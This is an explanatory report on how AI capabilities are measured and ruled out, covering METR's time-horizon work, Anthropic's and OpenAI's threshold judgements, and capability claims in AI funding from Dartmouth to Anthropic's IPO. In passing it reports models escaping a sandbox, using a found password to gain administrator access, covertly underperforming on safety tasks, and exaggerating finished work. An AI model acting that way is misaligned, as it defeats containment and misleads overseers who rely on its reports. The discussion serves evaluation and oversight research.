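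*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress was still exponential on some tasks, but models remained weaker where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

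Newsroom America explains that developers find it harder to apply reinforcement learning to work of this kind because success may be ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a new direction for research is one example. The date by which AI could do "anything" depends on the ability that improves most slowly, and no trend shows when AI will acquire an ability that nobody has yet found a way to measure.

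### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, adds a feedback loop to the trend. In its scenario, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in early 2027 and speed up AI research. The faster research produces better systems, which speed up research further, and AI greatly surpasses people within about a year.

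A loop like this could make each doubling shorter than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 131 / 0.1, or 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. With a 5% reduction instead, this would take about seven years. No real system would follow the formula to infinity, but the calculation shows that the forecast depends heavily on a percentage that is very hard to estimate.

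Kwa notes that horizons might eventually have to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI able to do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. But he also points out that changing the setting for this kind of growth in a later model by the AI 2027 team can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The team revised its forecasts in December 2025 with a new model, which predicted full automation of coding a few years later than the original model had. Naam reports that the team's leaders have since updated their views and again expect an explosive acceleration fairly soon.

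There is some evidence for the loop at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study that found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule.

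Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam's short horizons don't refute the finding, because an agent that can't reliably finish an hour's work alone may still save researchers a great deal of time if they check its work every few minutes. A doubled pace also doesn't mean that the pace will keep increasing. For the loop to take off, the help each improvement gives to the next has to more than offset the increasing difficulty of research.

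In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that after a system gains an ability, companies still have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over a similar period. If they are right, METR's trend could continue for years without AI doing most paid work.

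They also doubt that progress on benchmarks translates easily into progress on real tasks. When METR published its November update, Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended ones.

In a joint essay published in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several AI 2027 authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI. They also agreed that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether the feedback loop will produce one. The loop could run inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't settle this. But a company that automates its programming still has to wait for large experiments to finish and for new chips to arrive, and the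 length of the programming tasks AI can complete is weak evidence of how long either delay will last.

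## How developers try to show that a system cannot do something

AI companies also have to determine what their models cannot yet do. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a policy that requires extra precautions once a model reaches certain levels of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons or in automating AI research. Before releasing a model, they need evidence of whether it has reached these levels. A test meant to show that a system lacks a specified capability is called a rule-out evaluation.

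It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that during an outside partner's tests, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. This one event shows that the model can sometimes get past a sandbox, and a dangerous ability may matter even if the model succeeds only sometimes. A thousand tests in which the model stayed inside would not have shown that it was unable to get out, because it might not have tried, or it might have needed more time or a different tool.

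To show that a particular language model can't do AI research, developers have to argue from its failures, because nobody has a mathematical proof that it can't. Such a proof would be conclusive, like the proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop.

### What 60 failures show

Suppose a model attempts a task 60 times, independently, and always fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^60. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

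(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If the system's success rate were above 4.9%, it would have less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound, 5%. The probability that the success rate is below 4.9% also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A model with a 4.9% success rate has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 60 failures therefore do not rule out near-certain success for someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, testers would need about 5,840 failures in a row. If each attempt cost $26.54, the average cost per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, testing a single task this way would cost about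 $155,000.

The attempts also have to be independent. Sixty attempts may be five at each of 12 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. If they always did, the test would have only 12 independent results, and the upper bound would be 22%.

Even a huge number of failures only puts an upper bound on how often the model succeeds at those tasks with those prompts, tools and time limits. Because the attempts all use one method, they are weak evidence about what a better method would achieve.

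### Bringing out a model's best

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing time and further training to get a model's best performance. If testers do it badly, they may wrongly conclude that the model cannot do a task.

Models refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what they are able to do. Anthropic therefore ran much of its biological testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

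Models also stop too early. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 up to 300 turns per attempt, and it reached an average of 11.80 of 16 milestones. When the testing software prompted it to continue each time it stopped too soon, the average rose 7%, to 12.61.

More reasoning can also improve a model's results, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results against the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score. If the curve is still rising at the highest setting, the last point is not the best the model can do.

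Testers can't try every method of raising a model's score, so they may leave a safety margin. Suppose they think a model would need to score 80% on a test to be dangerous, and better tools have typically added up to 15 points. They could take precautions at 65%. But this margin is enough only if later improvements are no larger than past ones. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, more than twice this margin.

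A model may also do less than it can without saying so, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). A failure is therefore good evidence of inability only if there is reason to think the model was trying.

### The evidence for a ceiling

Developers combine several kinds of evidence to argue that a model falls below some level of ability, and each kind depends on an assumption that may be false.

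| Method | Reasoning | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of easier sub-tasks | A model that fails a necessary step can't do the whole job | The step really is necessary, and no person or tool will supply it |
| Strong elicitation with a safety margin | If the best known set-up falls well short, others will too | Later improvements will be smaller than the margin |
| Comparison with human experts | A model that does worse than experts can't replace them | The test covers the parts of the job that matter |
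| Expert judgement | People who know the work will notice what the model lacks | They have used the model enough, and they judge it accurately |
| Trends from earlier models | A model close to the trend probably has no surprising abilities | The ability follows the trend and doesn't appear suddenly |
| Experience after release | If the model could do it, somebody would have noticed | Enough people have tried, and successes become public |

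Sub-task tests take few resources to run, but they stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still assemble and package DNA. Anthropic described this ability as necessary but not sufficient for the much harder work of designing such shells for a purpose. Failure would have been evidence that the model couldn't do the design work. The model passed, so Anthropic could neither rule out that it could do the design work nor conclude that it could.

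Automatic scoring can also be wrong. Anthropic plans to drop one of its biological tests partly because the scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. A low score on such a test is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

Comparisons with people are more realistic but usually small. In one exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists could largely make up for their lack of expertise in this scenario. But with only five teams, even a large difference between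 the two groups could easily go unnoticed.

Experts can consider more than a test score captures, but they disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No specialist gave it a 4, which supports the claim that the model did not perform at the level of a world-leading expert for these reviewers. But the gap between the chemists suggests that a rating depends heavily on who is using the model and how.

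Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, citing the model's lack of original ideas as one reason. It also reported that better prompts and tools reduced some of the weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. This strengthens the argument because testers had tried to close those gaps.

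### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields, and reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the model couldn't automate AI research.

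Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The three months and the better tools served as a kind of safety margin, but the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

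METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the survey answers were compatible with any probability between 0% and 50%. A respondent who put the chance of a dangerous capability at 40% would have answered "unlikely", but hardly anyone would call that chance very low.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to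 correct its report.

Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if someone had underestimated the model because they misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey's introduction that their answers would be a main input into deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was sceptical of such self-reports anyway, because the developers in its trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. It especially doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had spent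 little time using.

A sample of 16 is also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers would have judged that Opus 4.6 met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. A larger survey would make such a miss less likely, but would not help if most of the staff misjudged the model in the same way.

METR's most important objection would apply even if the survey had been perfect. A model might greatly speed up AI research without completely replacing any researcher. It could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose what to study. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't do the whole job, it might still cause the rapid progress Anthropic was worried about. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, since Anthropic's conclusion about those fields depended on that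 claim.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Much of the case therefore rested on experience after release, which nobody could have used in deciding whether to release the model. This kind of evidence also works better for some abilities than others. Millions of users would probably notice if a model could do a researcher's whole job, but a company that used a model to speed up its own research might have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

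METR recommended an answer such as "<1% chance", a larger sample, more neutral wording, and measures of how quickly AI research was progressing. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't remove anything.

### Two conditions for Claude Fable 5.1

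Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports gains above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI's contribution to research and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In June, Anthropic judged a later model, Mythos 5, to be well below its human engineers and on the expected trend. The company then changed the threshold in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect in July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change.

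By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, either of two conditions was enough to meet the threshold. The substitution condition was that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration condition was that AI progress had sped up dramatically, probably for reasons related to automating research. In practice, Anthropic checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The acceleration condition covers the possibility METR had raised, that a model could greatly speed up research while people still did part of it.

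Anthropic no longer ran many of its older automated tests, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them. For the substitution condition, it relied mostly on its staff's extensive use of the model before release. Staff found that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished, ignored important instructions and kept repeating actions that weren't working. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This conclusion is still expert judgement, but it rests on many observed failures instead of a few forecasts. Anthropic didn't publish the examples, so outsiders can't check how serious the failures were.

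Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, based on faults its engineers had solved. The model receives the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at some point in the past, and has to work out what caused a fault. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench. Mythos 5.1 scored less, which is evidence that it can't replace them. Like other sub-task tests, CoBench can rule out that a model could replace the staff but can't establish that it could. A model that scored 95% might be very good at finding faults and still be unable to choose the next experiment.

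The strength of this evidence depends on whether 85% is the right figure and whether the model performed as well as it could on the test. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have ended its investigations early and used less of its computing budget, but doesn't think this changed the score much. The result shows that even a test built from a company's own work can rank two models in the wrong order.

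For the acceleration condition, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46). The intervals overlap so much that the index barely distinguishes the two models. Both scores exceed the trend from before Mythos Preview by a similar margin. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but with so few models since the jump, it is hard to tell one large step from a faster pace.

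Anthropic's other measures of acceleration showed no sustained doubling either. It redacted many of them from its August report. It acknowledges that they lag behind events, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release and looked at its scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did particularly well in a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, where it got constant feedback on its progress. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model did worse than experts at writing an open-ended research report and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is narrower and better supported than the claim that the model can't automate research.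 METR also said that it had not set out to check whether the model met Anthropic's threshold.

### Has the pace already doubled?

In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which is directly relevant to the acceleration condition. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

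Whether these figures meet the acceleration condition depends partly on its exact wording. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, which is just short of a doubling due to AI. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy as requiring that overall progress be twice as fast as it ever was for a sustained period before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause of the increase. The same figures would meet that condition.

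Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. She notes that the company wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

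Cotra also explains how research could speed up this much while people remained necessary. In a simple model, the rate at which researchers find improvements is proportional to

√(L × E),

where L is the amount of research labour and E is the computing power available for experiments. If E stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. To double overall progress, she estimates, improvements would have to come two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress and the growth in training computation is another. AI would therefore have to do for labour what a four- to ninefold speedup of every researcher would do. Cotra suggests that the true figure may now be about ten, because each further improvement is harder to find.

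Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits this estimate quite well. But METR suspects the staff's earlier answers, which averaged about four times for Mythos Preview, were too high. The formula is also only a rough guide to how research works, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for either.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's assessment appeared. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic again judged that its model did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees, mainly because of METR's estimate.

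METR's range includes values well below and well above two, so the published evidence neither shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold nor rules it out. Anthropic may be right that it has seen no sustained doubling, but the measures lag behind events, so there could have been one that Anthropic hasn't yet seen.

Mowshowitz complains more broadly that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by general impression. He agrees with its judgement that Fable 5.2 can't replace the rarest biological specialists, but wants to know what result would have changed that judgement. In one exercise, no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he can't tell what score would have been too high. His complaint is less fair to the 85% threshold on CoBench, which Anthropic stated before it released Mythos 5.1. Without a threshold stated in advance, a developer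 can always describe the next improvement as modest and leave the conclusion unchanged.

Better tests would help, but they are becoming difficult to build. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, states that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### When a developer can't rule an ability out

A developer that can't show whether a model has a dangerous ability can take precautions as if the model has it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level in cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It treated the model as High anyway because it couldn't rule this out.

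In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. "Treated as High" refers to the precautions OpenAI took and is not proof that Luna can do what the High level describes.

This practice reduces the number of things a developer has to show a system cannot do, but some remain. OpenAI also judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level in AI self-improvement or the Critical level in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks the testers ran, with what tools and for how long.

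Anthropic follows a similar practice for known biological and chemical weapons. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make one, so it applies the safeguards it would use if the model could. It has also restricted access to some of the model's biological abilities, although it judged that the model couldn't replace the specialists needed to develop new weapons.

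Precautions have drawbacks when the model turns out to be less capable than feared. OpenAI's safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models and sometimes interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic likewise accepts that Fable 5.1 will refuse some harmless requests.

Once a developer has put the safeguards for a threshold in place, it has less reason to find out whether the model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic says that in such cases it may spend less time discussing the question. Outsiders may then know how a company has restricted a model but have little idea what the model could do without the restrictions.

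## Capability claims in funding

Investors usually have to commit money before anyone can test the ability they are paying for. A claim about what AI will be able to do can therefore attract billions of dollars before anyone has built the system, and sometimes before anyone has seriously estimated how likely it is to work.

### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Suppose a start-up wants to build a machine that can do all human work, and its investors' share of a success would be worth $10 trillion. They expect the project to fail but give it a 1% chance. The expected value of a bet is the payoff multiplied by its probability:

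0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

By this calculation, the investors should be willing to spend up to $100 billion. But if the true chance is 0.01%, the expected value is only $1 billion. A $20 billion project breaks even at a 0.2% chance, so it is an excellent bet at 1% and a terrible one at 0.01%.

Being able to imagine the machine doesn't help investors judge whether the probability is above or below 0.2%. At most, it gives them a reason not to put the probability at zero. It also doesn't help them estimate when the machine might be built, which matters because an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere should value $100 billion in 20 years at about $15 billion today.

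If investors insist that a founder's chance of success is only 0.01%, the founder can still keep the expected return high by promising $1,000 trillion, which is more than everyone in the world now owns. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward so large that even a tiny chance they are honest seems to justify handing it over. Most people would keep the wallet, and one good reason to do so is that bigger promises are less likely to come true.

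Investors have good reason not to demand proof that a research project will succeed. Nobody can prove a result before doing the research, and venture capital works because a portfolio can survive many failures. If investors back 100 independent projects with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But they still need to estimate the probability, because if each project has a 0.01% chance, the chance of any success is only about 1%. The projects must also be fairly independent, since ten AI companies that rely on the same training methods may all disappoint at once.

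Paying in stages often makes more sense. A small first grant can be worthwhile even when the odds are very unclear, because the funder learns something before deciding whether to spend more.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence".

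"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) rests on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal also made a claim about feasibility, that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of its listed problems in a single summer. These problems included the use of language, self-improvement and creativity. At the time, researchers had written programs that played draughts and had simulated small networks of artificial nerve cells. Newell and Simon's theorem-proving program, Logic Theorist, was not yet running.

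The four asked for $13,500, and the foundation gave them $7,500, roughly $90,000 in today's money. Robert Morison, who handled the application, called the grant a "modest gamble" and said his colleagues hesitated to risk much on a field they found hard to grasp. The participants came and went during the summer of 1956, mostly pursued their own ideas, and didn't make the joint advance McCarthy had hoped for. The grant was still reasonable, because the foundation was paying a small sum to find out whether the subject was worth pursuing and didn't need to believe the conjecture. The US Defense Department later provided much larger sums. In 1963, its research agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included the institute's AI group.

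### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron with money from the US Navy. It works like a single unit of a neural network, with inputs x and adjustable weights w, but simply answers "yes" if the weighted total exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

After each mistake, the perceptron changes its weights slightly toward the right answer. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a simulation of it on a large IBM computer. After about 50 attempts, the program had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

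The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy planned to spend $100,000 and about a year on a first version that could read and write. Later versions would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech.

The demonstration gave no support for most of these predictions. Rosenblatt's learning rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but for some simple tasks none exist. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1 and "no" otherwise. Then w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Since the answer must be "no" when both inputs are 0, θ can't be negative. So w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1.

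The Navy funded the Mark I Perceptron, a machine with 400 light sensors that learned to recognise simple shapes and letters. It never learned to read and write in any ordinary sense. During the 1960s, military funders increasingly preferred programs based on explicit rules, and money for neural networks became scarce after Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the perceptron's limits in a 1969 book. Networks with more layers overcame these limits, and later versions now recognise faces and translate speech. Some of the 1958 predictions have therefore come true, but about half a century later, too late for a funder expecting results within a few years.

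### Two reports that stopped the money

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The organisers had chosen sentences that the rules could handle. Léon Dostert of Georgetown predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation research over the next decade.

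They then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the results. Its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended continued support for the computational study of language, but US funding for machine translation almost disappeared for more than a decade.

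ALPAC had good evidence about the systems of 1966 but weaker evidence about future ones. By 1977 a Canadian system called Météo was translating weather forecasts into French every day. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and simple sentences, so Météo was useful long before anyone could build a good general translator.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to the field, to assess AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. He had confident predictions like Simon's in mind, and he blamed the failure largely on combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to examine after five steps and 10^20 after 20, so success with toy problems was poor evidence that a program could solve real ones. The best British demonstration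 was Freddy, a robot at the University of Edinburgh that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities. Substantial public funding returned in 1983, when the government began a large computing programme in response to a Japanese one. Like ALPAC, Lighthill was largely right that known methods did not scale. But neither report showed that other methods would fail, and cutting funding for the search made it less likely that anyone would find them.

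### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83 and announced two days later that it had closed the sale, selling 1.127 billion shares worth about $93.5 billion. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give to buyers of its shares, contains capability claims that vary widely in strength. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that in the September draft, Anthropic predicted that AI would change the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. The founders wrote in a letter, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway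 AI* (2026), that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself". Both claims are about AI's long-term effects, which no test of a current model could establish.

Anthropic was more specific about its models' past behaviour. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges and then changed system settings. These incidents are demonstrated performance, although the company disclosed them as a risk rather than a selling point.

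The most important forecast concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. *Anthropic警示* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers a passage that Anthropic added on 2 November. In it, the company warned that it might soon meet its acceleration threshold, citing internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models, but judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also said that it had no plans to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, so investors shouldn't assume that it would make full use of such an ability.

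Sceptics quoted by IT之家 note that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) cites research arguing that stories about AI's abilities are essential to an industry that depends on venture capital and government money. The paper examines what purpose these stories serve, not whether they are true.

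A company can have a commercial motive for making a true claim, but the motive is a reason to look for evidence from someone else. In this case, METR separately estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That estimate supports the claim about faster research much better than it supports the comparison with electricity.

### What revenue shows

Anthropic's strongest evidence of what its models can do now may be its sales, since customers don't usually spend billions of dollars on something they find useless. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that the company's revenue was $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

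*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who paid by usage. These customers can stop as soon as the models disappoint them, so their payments are better evidence of current usefulness than a long contract would be, but weaker evidence of future income. Reuters reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the 2025 revenue.

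Revenue doesn't show which tasks the models do well or how much work people put into checking the results. Customers can also be wrong about the benefits, like the developers in METR's trial who thought AI was speeding them up. And a company can increase sales by charging less than its costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Most of its $104 billion loss for the first nine months was an accounting adjustment that reflects the company's rising value.

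The share price is justified only if revenue keeps growing. PitchBook (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis, so it would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year for about four years. By the same reasoning, a valuation of $1.75 trillion would require very roughly $630 billion to $820 billion, a range that includes Amazon's 2025 revenue of about $717 billion.

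In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), the blogger John Gruber says he thinks the price makes sense only for people who expect Anthropic to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. This is too strong, because Anthropic could reach PitchBook's figures by selling very good software tools to most large businesses. But it would need to sell far more than it does now, and its models would probably need to do many kinds of work that they can't yet do reliably.

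Investors who extrapolate sales figures have the same difficulty as those who extrapolate time horizons. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the returns for someone who buys at a valuation of $2 trillion, assuming that revenue after next year grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. Six quarters of sales history are compatible with revenue next year of about $193 billion, or of $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continues. At the higher figure, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year over ten years. At the lower figure, the return is 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds.

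### Paying for data centres

By November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo. This is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments are spread over many years. Some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, Mills reports, and Anthropic warned that it could end up paying for expensive equipment it didn't need. It had also underestimated its needs in the past. Unlike the Rockefeller Foundation with its $7,500, Anthropic can't wait for the results of one stage before it promises to pay for the next.

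The large technology companies that build data centres justify them partly by comparing the risks of building too little and too much. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, since Alphabet could put spare capacity to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case to Meta's investors in October 2025, saying that Meta would be ready if superintelligence came early, and that if it came late, Meta would use the computers for its existing business and slow down construction until it needed more.

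This is a better argument than the bare appeal to a huge payoff, because it includes what the company keeps if the hoped-for ability never arrives. Suppose a data centre costs C, is worth V if the ability arrives and S if it doesn't. The company breaks even when the probability of success is

p = (C − S) / (V − S).

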